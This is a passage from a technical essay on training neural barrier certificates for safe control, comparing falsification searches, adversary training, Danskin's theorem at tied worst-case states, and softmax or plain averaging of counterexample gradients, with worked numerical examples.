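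In Luo and Ma's algorithm as printed, CRABS draws random candidates only when it starts to train a new certificate. Ten thousand random starts would almost certainly include some that lead to a peak with p = 0.001, but only if the peak already exists. The population can also lose coverage during training. When an update flattens a peak, its candidates climb to neighbouring peaks, and they do not return if a deep valley forms behind them. Replacing 5% of the candidates with random states in every iteration would remedy this with little extra computation. Those 500 new starts would miss a peak with p = 0.001 about 61% of the time in one iteration, but less than 1% of the time over ten.

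### Searching without gradients

All these methods need the gradient of U. A physical machine or a complicated simulator may not provide one, and where a motor is at its limit the gradient can be too small to use. Engineers who test such systems instead try inputs and observe the results. They call this falsification because the aim is to find a run that violates a specification. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main approaches. Most of them minimise a robustness score, which measures how far a run is from violating the specification and so plays the role of −U. Each trial needs a simulation, so the usual measure of a method is how little simulation it needs to find a violation.

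Bayesian optimisation chooses each trial using a statistical model fitted to the earlier ones. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every state. One common rule, GP-UCB, selects the state where the prediction plus a multiple of the uncertainty is largest. Suppose the multiple is 2 and the model predicts U = −0.2 ± 0.05 at one state and U = −0.4 ± 0.3 at another. The totals are −0.1 and 0.2, so the rule selects the second state, where the prediction is lower but a violation is more plausible. The method relies on assumptions about how smoothly U varies, and Elimelech and colleagues note that its performance can drop sharply when a complex specification breaks them.

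Evolutionary methods keep a population of candidates instead of a model, and combine and mutate the more successful ones to produce the next generation. The widely used CMA-ES draws its candidates from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes that distribution towards the best of them. The cross-entropy method similarly refits its distribution to the best samples in each round.

A distribution with a single centre tends to settle on one peak and miss the others. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) measured this on a toy problem, an inverted pendulum and a lunar lander, all of which can fail in several distinct ways. The cross-entropy method and adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find likely failures, both scored below 0.5 on a measure of how much of the true range of failures they covered. A diffusion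 model trained to generate disturbances that lead to failure covered more of the range but took longer to run.

*Where World Models Break* (2026) directly compares methods of searching for inputs on which a learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, fails badly. Each method could test only 64 of 12,016 candidate inputs per run, and a run succeeded if it found an input with a failure score of at least 1.60.

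| Method | Runs that succeeded | Mean best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 10.9% | 1.512 |
| GP-UCB | 40.6% | 1.547 |
| BasinLens (the paper's own method) | 54.7% | 1.572 |

Random search's success rate suggests that about 0.18% of the candidates reach the threshold. At that rate, by the restart formula, random search would need about 290 trials to match what GP-UCB achieved with 64. BasinLens's lead over GP-UCB in successful runs is less certain, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two were equally good. Its lead in mean best score is clearer.

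The mean best scores of random search and BasinLens differ by only 4%, but their success rates differ by a factor of five. A better search therefore matters greatly when the designer needs to know whether any state crosses a threshold, and much less when the designer needs training states that are nearly as bad as the worst. The comparison used world models and a fixed list of candidates, so the methods may rank differently on a barrier certificate.

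Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, used gradient-free searches while training a controller to steer a vessel according to the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. In every training iteration, a search looked for movements of a second vessel that would make the controller break a rule. It stopped at the first violation or when its budget ran out, and the resulting encounter went into a pool of training scenarios.

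They compared CMA-ES, particle swarm optimisation and simulated annealing, each over ten random seeds. In particle swarm optimisation, candidates move towards the best points that they and the rest of the swarm have found. Simulated annealing often accepts moves to worse points at first and rarely does so later. In randomly generated encounters where the rules required the controller to act, controllers trained with any of the three searches complied 89 to 90% of the time, compared with 78% for one trained on random encounters. In encounters taken from the training pools, compliance was 72 to 73%, compared with 36%.

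Training with a search made a large difference here, although the choice of search hardly mattered. But the controllers trained with a search reached their destination in only 44 to 47% of the random encounters, against 75% for the controller trained on random encounters. Müller and colleagues had tuned the learning settings for that controller and reused them for the rest, which may explain part of the drop.

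Gradient methods suit a neural barrier certificate better than they suit most of these systems. The step condition covers only one step, so the search is over single states rather than sequences of inputs. Computing U takes a few network passes, and computing its full gradient takes only a few times as much computation, even with ten state variables. Gradient-free trials are most useful as a supplement in flat regions, or for checking on the real simulator whether a state that looks bad under the learned dynamics model is actually bad.

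### Training an adversary

The searches described so far begin with no general knowledge of where failures occur. A designer can instead train a second network, an adversary, to choose disturbances that make the controller fail. After training, the adversary can respond to any state without a new search. Müller and colleagues note that this approach suits long sequences of inputs, but that the training is laborious and must be repeated for each system.

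It also runs into the same problem as reusing candidates, because the adversary learns the weaknesses of one controller and the controller then changes. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) turn a model of ordinary traffic into an adversary for a self-driving planner by training it to make one or two surrounding vehicles behave aggressively. Because they consider training both sides at once notoriously unstable, they train the adversary against a fixed planner, then freeze the adversary and train the planner against it, for a single round. The frozen adversary was not trained against the new planner, so it may miss weaknesses that the second stage creates. To limit this, they keep the new planner close to the old one, and they derive a bound on the error that freezing causes locally.

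*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) alternates between training an adversary and improving a fallback policy, which takes over when safety is at risk. The adversary looks for the disturbance with the least total effort that makes the fallback fail. Because the fallback changes during training, the method retrains the adversary against the final version. One round of alternation was enough in all the paper's experiments.

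The least effort that causes failure then serves as a barrier function. A state is in the certified region if making the fallback fail from there takes at least a chosen amount of effort. An adversary that misses the easiest attack will overestimate this effort and let in states that should be outside. So and colleagues prove their guarantees for the exact least effort and warn that these do not automatically extend to the learned approximation. Their experiments compare the resulting safety filter with other filters but do not measure how often the adversary finds the easiest attack.

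## Why the gradient at one worst-case state can mislead training

Let U(φ, s) be the violation at state s under certificate parameters φ, and let M(φ) be the largest value of U(φ, s) over the allowed set of states S. Once the inner search returns a worst-case state, the outer training steps against the gradient of U with respect to φ at that state. To see when this step lowers M(φ), we hold S fixed. If the certified region moves with φ, the gradient gains an extra term.

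### One worst-case state

When φ changes, the worst-case state usually moves too, so it isn't obvious that one can differentiate U with the state held still. The envelope theorem justifies this. Let s* be the only worst-case state at the current φ. Under any other parameters, M is at least as large as U at s*, because s* is still an allowed state. At the current φ the two are equal. As functions of φ, then, U at s* touches M from below. If both have a gradient at that point, the gradients must agree, since otherwise U at s* would rise above M on one side. So

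∇M(φ) = ∇_φ U(φ, s*)

Suppose φ is a single number, U(φ, s) = φs − s²/2, and S is the interval from −2 to 2. At φ = 1, the worst-case state is s = 1, where U = 0.5 and the slope of U in φ is 1. Raising φ to 1.1 increases U at s = 1 to 0.6. The new worst-case state is s = 1.1, where U = 0.605. Moving to the new state adds only 0.005, and this amount shrinks with the square of the change in φ.

The touching argument assumes that M has a gradient, as does *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020), which extends Milgrom and Segal's version of the theorem from one parameter to many. This assumption can fail when several states tie for the worst.

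### Several worst-case states

A theorem that Danskin published in the 1960s covers ties. It requires S to be compact, which for a set of states means closed and bounded. U must be continuous, and at every state it must be differentiable in φ, with a gradient that varies continuously with φ and s together. M then has a rate of change in every direction d:

M′(φ; d) = the maximum of d · ∇_φ U(φ, s) over all worst-case states s

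The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A small step along d changes the violation at each tied state at its own rate, and M changes at the largest of these rates (the slowest fall, if the violation falls at every tied state). If there is only one worst-case state, the theorem also guarantees that M has a gradient, which the envelope theorem assumes.

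Luo and Ma's U is the worst of five predictions, so it has kinks where two predictions tie for worst. Maximising over pairs of a state and a prediction removes these kinks. Two predictions for the same state can then tie, just as two states can.

Suppose two states are equally bad, and the gradients of U in two parameters are g₁ = (2, 1) at the first and g₂ = (−1, 1) at the second. Per unit of learning rate, a step against g₁ lowers the first violation by 5, the squared length of g₁. It raises the second by −g₁ · g₂ = −(−2 + 1) = 1, so the maximum also rises. A step against g₂ lowers the second violation by 2 and raises the first by 1. But a step along (0, −1) lowers both by 1.

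Removing the constant 0.1 from the cubic example's motion makes the motion symmetric and produces such a conflict. The certificate is h(s) = φ₀ + φ₁s − s², with φ₀ = 1 and φ₁ = 0, and the search stays on the interval from −1 to 1. The states 0.577 and −0.577 then tie at U = 0.246, and their next states are 1.116 and −1.116. The gradients of U with respect to (φ₀, φ₁) are (−1, −1.116) and (−1, 1.116), with an inner product of −0.246.

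| Update with learning rate 0.1 | U at 0.577 | U at −0.577 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| Against the gradient at 0.577 | 0.021 | 0.271 |
| Increase φ₀ only | 0.146 | 0.146 |

The single-gradient step tilts h upwards on the right to bring the next state, 1.116, into the region, and this lowers h on the left. Increasing φ₀ raises h everywhere.

This problem does not arise when the aim is to lower a minimum. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), a study of attacks that alter both an input and a model, proves this for an attacker who wants to lower the smallest loss over a set of inputs. A step against a non-zero gradient at any one minimiser lowers the loss there, and the minimum can be no higher than that loss. Liu and colleagues' U is a minimum over 16 motor inputs, so a tie between two inputs at one boundary state is harmless, but a tie between two boundary states can still mislead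 training.

### A false corollary

Mądry and colleagues derive a corollary from Danskin's theorem that rules out such examples. It states that the negative of the gradient at any maximiser, if nonzero, is a descent direction for the maximum, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers the maximum. Their proof shows that the maximum's rate of change along the gradient itself is at least the gradient's squared length, so a small enough step along the gradient raises the maximum. The opposite step would lower it if the maximum had a gradient there, but at a tie the maximum may have a kink and rise in both directions. In the two-parameter example, M rises at rate 5 along g₁ and at rate 1 against it.

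*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) identified the error and gave a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. Cevher, one of the same authors, gives a simpler example in the slides *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*. The maximum of xδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |x|. At x = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but x = 0 is already the minimum of |x|, so any step raises it. The example with g₁ and g₂ differs because a good direction exists, but neither gradient alone gives it.

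### The shortest vector

The convex hull of the gradients can be used to find a good direction. It is the set of all weighted averages of the gradients, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For g₁ and g₂, the hull is the line segment of points (3λ − 1, 1), where λ is the weight on g₁. The shortest vector in the hull is (0, 1), at λ = ⅓, and a step against this vector lowers both violations at rate 1.

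The same construction works for any number of tied states. Let v be the shortest vector in the convex hull of their gradients, and let g be any of those gradients. Moving slightly from v towards g stays in the hull, so it cannot give a shorter vector, which means v · g is at least |v|². A step against v therefore lowers every tied violation at a rate of at least |v|². If v is zero, no direction lowers all of them at a positive rate.

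Latorre and colleagues base their method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on this idea. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the computation and adapts it to language tasks. The method collects M adversarial examples, computes the gradient of the loss at each, and solves for the weighted combination of gradients that gives the steepest descent. Solving for the weights requires only the inner products between the gradients, so most of the extra work is in finding the M examples and computing their gradients. Plain averaging of the gradients is simpler but lacks the same guarantee.

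The guarantee covers only the states the search has found. Suppose a third state ties with the other two and has the gradient (0, −1). If the search misses it, the step against (0, 1) raises its violation at rate 1. With all three gradients, the shortest vector is zero, which means no direction lowers all three violations.

Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on CIFAR10 against ordinary adversarial training, which uses the gradient at an example found by projected gradient ascent. To stay close to the theorem's conditions, they used networks with smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. They also left out batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output using its mean and spread over the current batch of images. They report that robustness rose more steeply with DDi early in training, and that DDi was more stable. Cevher plots robust accuracy, the share of images classified correctly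 under attack, over 200 passes through the training data. He also shows runs that restore batch normalisation, non-smooth activations and momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next.

Ordinary training of networks with both ReLU and batch normalisation still performed better, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain this. The robustness of such a network evidently depends mainly on something other than whether the update is correct at ties. The gain they claim is in the early stages of training, whereas a certificate designer cares most about the final maximum.

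Certificates may nevertheless suit DDi better than standard image classifiers do. DDi helped when networks had smooth activations and no batch normalisation, and a certificate's designer can choose both. In continuous time, the designer already has a reason to avoid ReLU, because U depends on the slope of h, and the slope of a ReLU network jumps at its kinks.

### Ties and near-ties

One objection is that exact ties almost never occur, and Danskin's theorem partly supports this. Under the theorem's conditions, M is locally Lipschitz: near any φ, it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in φ. M therefore has a gradient at almost every φ. Wherever it does, all the worst-case states share that gradient by the touching argument, so the corollary holds there. Mądry and colleagues similarly expect training never to hit the problematic kinks of ReLU networks, because those points have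 measure zero.

But training takes steps of finite size, so near-ties matter too. Suppose the violation at the first state exceeds the violation at the second by Δ, and the gradients are again g₁ = (2, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 1). With learning rate η, a step against g₁ lowers the first violation by 5η and raises the second by η. If η is greater than Δ, the maximum rises. The maximum falls most when η = Δ/6, which leaves the two states tied, so the next step against either gradient alone can raise the maximum.

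Training that always lowers the highest peak tends to bring it level with others. Mądry and colleagues found, using restarts, that the peaks on image classifiers are already close in height, and Cevher also shows this.

A near-tie does harm only if the parameter gradients conflict, and these measurements do not include the angles between them. The gradients for perturbed copies of one image may largely agree, since each update pushes the network towards the same label. The gradients at two states on opposite sides of a certified region are less likely to agree, as the symmetric cubic shows. A designer can check for conflict by computing the inner products between the gradients at the end points of several climbs. A negative inner product means that a small step against either gradient raises the other violation.

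Even then, the harm may be temporary if the search finds the new worst-case state before every step. Start the two-parameter example with both violations at 0:

| Step | First violation | Second violation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against g₁ | −5η | η | η |
| Against g₂ | −4η | −η | −η |
| Against g₂ | −3η | −3η | −3η |

Three steps against the shortest vector also lower the maximum to −3η. The single-gradient steps use g₁ once and g₂ twice, in proportion to the weights ⅓ and ⅔. If the search kept returning the first state instead, each step would raise the violation at the second state by η.

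More generally, single-gradient training can work when U is convex in φ. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives Danskin's theorem for this case, in which the convex hull of the worst-case gradients is the subdifferential of M, the set of slopes of all the flat surfaces that touch the graph of M from below. A small enough step against any vector in this set brings φ closer to the parameters that minimise M, even if M rises for a while. This applies to h(s) = φ₀ + φ₁s − s², because its U is linear in φ. A neural certificate's U need not be convex in φ, so the same progress is not guaranteed.

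Repeatedly correcting the latest failure can also fail to converge. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues model adversarial training as a game in which the classifier and the adversary alternate best responses to each other. They prove that this process may not converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique pure equilibrium at which the classifier is robust. A best response is usually a much larger change than one gradient step, so the result is most relevant to a designer who fully refits the certificate to the latest counterexample before searching again.

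### When the search returns only an approximate maximum

Danskin's theorem requires the true worst-case states, which gradient ascent rarely finds exactly. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply to adversarial training, but says the method seems to work well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

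If the search stops near the true peak, the gradient is less accurate than the value. In the example U(φ, s) = φs − s²/2 with φ = 1, a search that stops at s = 0.9 finds U = 0.495, which is 1% below the maximum, but the slope in φ there is 0.9, which is 10% too small. Near a smooth peak, the error in U grows with the square of the distance from the peak, while the error in the gradient generally grows in proportion to the distance. On a broad, flat peak, the search can find almost the right value and still return a poor gradient. With a single worst-case state, a small step against the computed gradient still lowers the maximum as long as the error in the gradient is shorter, as a vector, than the true gradient.

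Even when no states tie for the worst case, a search that stops at a local maximum below the global one can mislead training. Mądry and colleagues point out that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller set around it. They apply the theorem to that smaller set and conclude that the training step makes progress on the example found. But the theorem then doesn't show how the step affects U in the rest of S.

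In the cubic example with its constant 0.1 restored, and again with h(s) = φ₀ + φ₁s − s², a climb that ends at s = −0.577 reaches U = 0.033. With learning rate 0.1, a step against the gradient there lowers this value to −0.171 but raises U at s = 0.577 from 0.479 to 0.503. A smaller step would still raise U at s = 0.577, but by less. Another climb to the same lower peak now finds no violation, although the worst violation, at s = 0.577, has grown.

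For the same reason, a falling training loss is weak evidence that the maximum is falling. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss at their adversarial examples decrease steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR10, but they measured it only at the examples their search found. Their tests with other attacks are better evidence. On MNIST, accuracy was 98.8% on unperturbed images and still 89.3% under the strongest attack they tested, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

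The approximate gradient can also be zero. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case where a suboptimal inner solution makes it zero, so gradient descent cannot proceed. This happens easily when the training loss penalises only positive values of U. In the original cubic example, some climbs stop at the left edge, where U is negative. The penalty and its gradient are both zero there, so training leaves φ unchanged even though there are counterexamples at both inner peaks.

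## What averaging over several maxima achieves

Luo and Ma, like Liu, Liu and Dolan, average the gradients over many candidate states instead of computing the shortest vector in the gradients' convex hull. How much this helps depends on how they weight the candidates.

### What each kind of average lowers

Suppose the search returns m candidates. Let Uᵢ be the violation at candidate i and gᵢ its gradient with respect to φ. Each training step moves φ against a weighted sum of these gradients, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1.

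The simplest choice is to give all the weight to the worst candidate, to lower the largest of the m violations. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) does this with sampled trajectories. It picks one with the largest loss and follows a subgradient of that loss (a substitute for the gradient that also exists at kinks).

Luo and Ma give every candidate in C the same weight. If the candidates are fixed, this lowers the mean violation, which can be negative even when some candidate has a positive U. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) draws the same contrast between ordinary deep learning, which minimises an average loss over random samples, and certification, which needs a guarantee at every state. However, Luo and Ma's sampler concentrates candidates where U is large rather than sampling C at random, and this changes the objective.

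Liu and colleagues keep the worst states in the batch and weight them with the softmax function:

wᵢ = exp(τUᵢ) / (exp(τU₁) + … + exp(τU_m))

The printed formula has no τ, which is equivalent to setting τ = 1. It also sums only the softmax values, and because that sum is always 1, its gradient is zero. The text describes a weighted loss, so presumably each weight multiplies the violation at its state.

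The effect of τ depends on the units of U. The worst violation Liu and colleagues found for their final quadcopter certificate was 15.19, and the mean was 1.75. With τ = 1, a state at 15.19 gets nearly 700,000 times the weight of a state at 1.75. If two violations differ by only 0.1, the larger gets 1.1 times the weight of the smaller. With τ fixed, the method therefore moves from training almost entirely on the worst state towards weighting all the states equally as the violations shrink.

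### The smoothed maximum

On a fixed set of states S, the smoothed maximum of U is

F(φ) = (1/τ) log ∫ exp(τU(φ, s)) ds

where the integral runs over S. When one differentiates F, the logarithm puts the integral in the denominator, and the exponential produces a factor τ that cancels 1/τ. This leaves

∇F(φ) = ∫ p(s) ∇_φ U(φ, s) ds, with p(s) = exp(τU(φ, s)) / ∫ exp(τU(φ, r)) dr

So ∇F is exactly the mean gradient under the density proportional to exp(τU), the density Luo and Ma's sampler is designed to sample from. If their candidates were exact samples from it and C stayed fixed, the unweighted mean of the candidates' gradients would be an unbiased estimate of ∇F. The candidates are already concentrated where U is large, so adding softmax weights would apply the factor exp(τU) twice.

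In practice the points are not true samples. In the cubic example, about half of them stay at each inner peak, so training lowers something close to the average height of the two peaks.

For m fixed states, a sum replaces the integral:

F_m = (1/τ) log(exp(τU₁) + … + exp(τU_m))

The gradient of F_m is the softmax-weighted sum of the gᵢ. The sum of exponentials is at least its largest term and at most m times that term, so F_m is at least the maximum and exceeds it by at most ln(m)/τ. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives this bound with 1/τ as a temperature. For Luo and Ma's settings of 10,000 states and τ = 30, the excess is at most 0.31.

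If F_m is at most 0, all m states satisfy the condition. A positive F_m does not imply a violation. If all 10,000 states had U = −0.2, they would all satisfy the condition, but F_m would be 0.11. Conversely, the integral version, F, can be negative even when U is positive at a sufficiently narrow peak. In the cubic example, the maximum is 0.479, but F is only about 0.40 because the peak is narrow.

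A larger τ brings F_m closer to the maximum. *Thinking Inside the Ball* (2021), which minimises the largest of N losses through this kind of smoothing, sets τ in proportion to log N divided by the desired accuracy. For 10,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, τ has to be about 921. A state 0.01 below the worst then gets one ten-thousandth of the worst state's weight, so training is again close to using the worst state alone, and the weights can change abruptly from one step to the next. *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing* (2025) shows that no equally smooth function can approximate the maximum much better than LogSumExp does. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), which smooths maxima in control problems, suggests changing τ gradually during training.

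*Thinking Inside the Ball* also shows how to reuse samples drawn before the parameters changed. It multiplies each sampled gradient by exp(τ(new loss − old loss)), which corrects for the change as long as the parameters stay close to their old values. In a certificate with τ = 30, a candidate whose U has risen by 0.1 since sampling would get about 20 times its old weight. Luo and Ma keep the weights equal and rely on the candidates to move.

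### A mistake that automatic differentiation invites

The objective can also be the weighted mean of the violations, w₁U₁ + … + w_mU_m, which never exceeds the maximum, unlike F_m, which is always at least the maximum. *Comparison of Methods Generalizing Max- and Average-Pooling* (2021) shows that the derivative of this mean with respect to τ is the variance of the violations under the softmax weights, so the mean rises towards the maximum as τ grows.

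The weights also depend on φ. If the software differentiates through them, the coefficient of gᵢ becomes wᵢ(1 + τ(Uᵢ − A)), where A is the weighted mean. That coefficient is negative for any state whose violation is more than 1/τ below A, so training increases the violation there.

Suppose the violations are 0.3 and 0.2 and τ = 30. The softmax weights are 0.953 and 0.047, but differentiating through the weights changes the coefficients on the two gradients to 1.088 and −0.088. Because the second coefficient is negative, the step pushes the violation of 0.2 up, even though it is also a counterexample. Treating the weights as constants avoids this and gives the gradient of F_m. It is unclear from Liu and colleagues' formula which version they ran.

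### When the mean lowers every violation

In the earlier example with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1), the mean gradient is (0.5, 1). Its inner products with the two gradients are 2 and 0.5, so a step against it lowers both violations at those rates.

Averaging the gradients does not always lower both violations. If the gradients are (10, 1) and (−1, 1), their mean is (4.5, 1), and a step against it lowers the first state's violation at rate 46 but raises the second's at rate 3.5. Following the first gradient alone would raise the second violation at rate 9, so averaging reduces the increase but does not prevent it. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is still (0, 1), and a step against it lowers both violations at rate 1.

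The problem arises because the gradients have different lengths. Scaling each gradient to length 1 before averaging gives a step that lowers both violations, at rates of about 1.84 and 0.26. With two states, this works unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, but with three or more it can fail. It also requires a separate gradient for each state.

Minimizing a plain mean can keep raising the second violation if nothing changes the weights. Softmax weights limit how far the largest violation can rise. The true maximum never exceeds F_m, which starts at most ln(m)/τ above it. If each step is small enough to lower F_m, the true maximum therefore never rises more than ln(m)/τ above its starting value, which is 0.023 for two states and τ = 30.

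The cubic example shows the difference over several steps. The certificate is again h(s) = φ₀ + φ₁s − s², and the search stays on the interval from −1 to 1. The two inner peaks start at 0.479 and 0.033, and the learning rate is 0.1. For the plain mean, half the candidates are at each peak. The table gives the maximum of U after each step.

| Step | Plain mean | Worst only | Softmax, τ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
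| 0 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| 1 | 0.367 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.080 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.007 | −0.007 |
| 4 | 0.031 | −0.100 | |
| 5 | −0.082 | | |

The plain mean is slowest because it puts half its weight on a peak that was barely a violation at the start and is negative after one step. Worst-only training lowers the high peak quickly, but it raises the other one twice and then has to lower that one too. Softmax weighting puts nearly all the weight on the high peak at first and divides it more evenly once the peaks are close. It needs one step fewer than worst-only training here, but by a margin of 0.014, so another learning rate could reverse that order.

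### How harmless maxima dilute a severe one

With a plain mean, a severe violation counts for less as the search finds more harmless maxima. Suppose one maximum has U = 0.3 and gradient (1, 0), and 99 others have U = −0.3 and gradient (0, 1). A step against the mean gradient lowers the severe violation at rate 0.01, a hundredth of the rate from stepping against its own gradient. If the 99 gradients are instead (−0.1, 0), the mean is (−0.089, 0) and the step raises the severe violation, because the 99 small opposing gradients together outweigh the large one.

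With softmax weights and τ = 30, each harmless peak in this example gets less than a ten-millionth of the severe peak's weight. Dilution returns when many other candidates are close in height to the worst one. About 20 candidates that are each 0.1 lower than the worst one together match its weight. At a gap of 0.3 it takes about 8,100, which is still within Luo and Ma's population of 10,000. Duplicates also add weight: if 400 climbs reach the same peak, its gradient is counted 400 times.

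A designer can also remove from the loss every state where the condition holds. Shakhesi and colleagues do this by summing penalties of the form ReLU(violation). They train until the loss is zero at every sampled state, and if that takes too long, they reinitialise the network and restart training. Unlike the smoothed maximum, this loss reaches zero exactly when all the samples pass. But each of 99 violations of 0.01 still has the same weight in the gradient for φ as one violation of 0.5.

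### Maxima just below the highest

Whether a lower peak matters depends on how far it is below the highest peak and on the size of the training step. If each Uᵢ changes by at most L per unit change in φ, a step of length r can lower the highest peak and raise the value at any other state by at most Lr each. Only states with values within 2Lr of the maximum can therefore be the worst after the step. In the first step of the cubic example with worst-only training, this margin is about 0.50 and the gap between the peaks is 0.446, so the lower peak already matters. With a learning rate of 0.01, the margin would be 0.05, too small for the lower peak to matter at that step.

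The local reduction method in semi-infinite programming is built on this idea. Semi-infinite programming studies problems with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints, such as choosing φ so that U(φ, s) ≤ 0 for every s in a fixed set. *Primal-dual path following method for nonlinear semi-infinite programs with semi-definite constraints* (Okuno and Fukushima, 2018) describes the method as finding all local maximisers of the constraint function over s whose value is within a margin δ of the maximum. Under certain conditions there are finitely many, and each moves smoothly as the variables change. Near the current variables, the infinitely many constraints are then equivalent to one constraint per maximiser, and the method chooses its step by solving a small problem with linear approximations of these constraints.

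For a certificate, one could choose the shortest step that brings every tracked peak down to 0. In the cubic example, this step combines the gradients at the higher and lower peaks in a ratio of about 5 to 1 and gives h(s) = 1.236 + 0.2s − s². It is about twice as long as the first worst-only step in the table. One step brings both peaks to exactly 0 because U is linear in φ here and the peaks do not move. A neural certificate would need repeated steps. Averaging uses the same peaks but sets their weights by a formula, whereas local reduction computes the weights from the peaks' heights and the conflicts between their gradients.

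The conditions are demanding, however. U must be smooth, and it must curve downwards at each tracked peak in every direction the constraints leave free. A certificate made of ReLU units has kinks, and a policy at its limit can produce flat peaks. Okuno and Fukushima also assume that each constraint is convex in the variables, which may not hold when the variables are network weights. Averaging can be used without these conditions, but it has no comparable guarantee.

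A designer can also keep every worst-case state found so far. In semi-infinite programming this is Blankenship and Falk's algorithm, which adds the most violated constraint to a list in each round and then solves for variables that satisfy the whole list. This prevents the certificate from undoing earlier repairs, but progress can be slow. *An adaptive discretization method solving semi-infinite optimization problems* (Seidel and Küfer, 2019) gives an example with two variables in which each new solution lies halfway between two earlier ones, and an accuracy of 10⁻⁶ takes about 20 rounds. A slightly modified version of the example needs only four rounds when the method also uses the rate at which the worst point moves as the variables change. The example has only one maximum at a time, so the slowness comes from that maximum's movement, and having several maxima would not remove it.

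### The evidence from certificates

Luo and Ma write that in practice it is "more efficient and reliable" to average over several local maxima, but they report no run with a single maximum. The one variant of CRABS they test replaces the learned certificate with one they designed by hand. This comparison shows that training the certificate matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

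Liu and colleagues give two reasons for using a batch. The first is deadlock, where repairing one counterexample creates a violation at another. Averaging often helps, but it can fail, for example when the gradients are (10, 1) and (−1, 1). The second is that the search stops short of the true maximum and so returns an inaccurate gradient. They argue that a larger batch contains better counterexamples and that averaging cancels the remaining errors.

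Averaging cancels errors only if they point in different directions. In the earlier example U(φ, s) = φs − s²/2, with φ = 1 and the peak at s = 1, suppose the climbs start evenly spread between −2 and 2, and each stops after covering 90% of its distance to the peak. Three quarters of them start to the left of the peak and stop before reaching it. A single climb gives a slope that is off by 0.125 on average, and averaging all the slopes only reduces the error to 0.1. Choosing the climb that reached the highest U would remove nearly all of the error. Averaging would work better with Luo and Ma's noise, because that noise scatters candidates about evenly on both sides of a smooth peak.

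The appendix to Liu and colleagues' paper reports how long training took, for different batch sizes, to bring the loss below a threshold:

| Batch size | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|
| 1 | did not finish |
| 10 | 2.50 |
| 50 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 1.88 |
| 500 | 11.00 |

The paper's main text cites these results as evidence that the method needs large batches, but 50 to 100 states were enough. The difference between 10 and 50 states may be due to chance. Five runs that differed only in their random seed took 14 hours on average with a spread of 4 hours, which is proportionally larger than the difference between 2.50 and 1.88.

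The failure at batch size 1 doesn't show that averaging helped, because batch size changes both the search and the training step. With one candidate, there is nothing to average, but the search also makes only one climb and may often miss the worst-case state. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the search at 50 climbs and comparing training on the worst end point, the softmax-weighted sum, the plain mean and the shortest vector. Neither Luo and Ma nor Liu and colleagues report such a comparison.

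*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) isolates a different factor, the source of the counterexamples. One version of its method enumerates the regions where the certificate fails, while the other samples states uniformly and keeps those that violate a condition. Both versions use the same buffer sizes, update rules and verification schedules. On a robot arm, enumeration led to a verified certificate after about 2,129 iterations, while uniform sampling had produced none after 5,000. As training makes violations rarer, a uniform sample contains fewer of them, and weighting can't make up for violations that are missing from the batch.

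Other recent methods also train on sets of counterexamples. *Hyperlyve* (2026) is a verifier for neural Lyapunov functions, which certify stability rather than safety. In each round it returns counterexamples from across the domain, and its training loop accumulates them and adds new sample points. The paper presents this as an advantage over methods that use one counterexample per round. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses two loss terms, one over a random batch and one over a buffer of adversarial points. The separate term lets the designer choose how much the adversarial points count, regardless of the number of random points.

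### Average against worst-case training on images

Image classifiers provide a more direct comparison, with types of attack in place of peaks. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, attacked each training image in two or three ways. They trained either on all the resulting images, which lowers the average loss over attack types, or only on the version of each image with the highest loss. They measured accuracy on 1,000 test images, counting an image as correct only if the classifier withstood every attack.

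| Test | Average training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three kinds of pixel noise | 49.9% | 52.4% |
| MNIST, pixel noise and rotations | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR10, two kinds of pixel noise | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR10, pixel noise and rotations | 65.2% | 65.7% |

"Rotations" here includes small shifts of the image. Worst-case training did better in all four tests, but with 1,000 images a gap of a point or two can easily be chance. Tramèr and Boneh note that most images were robust either to every type of attack or to none, which leaves little room for the two strategies to differ. Even by its own measure, accuracy averaged over attack types, average training did better in only one of the four tests.

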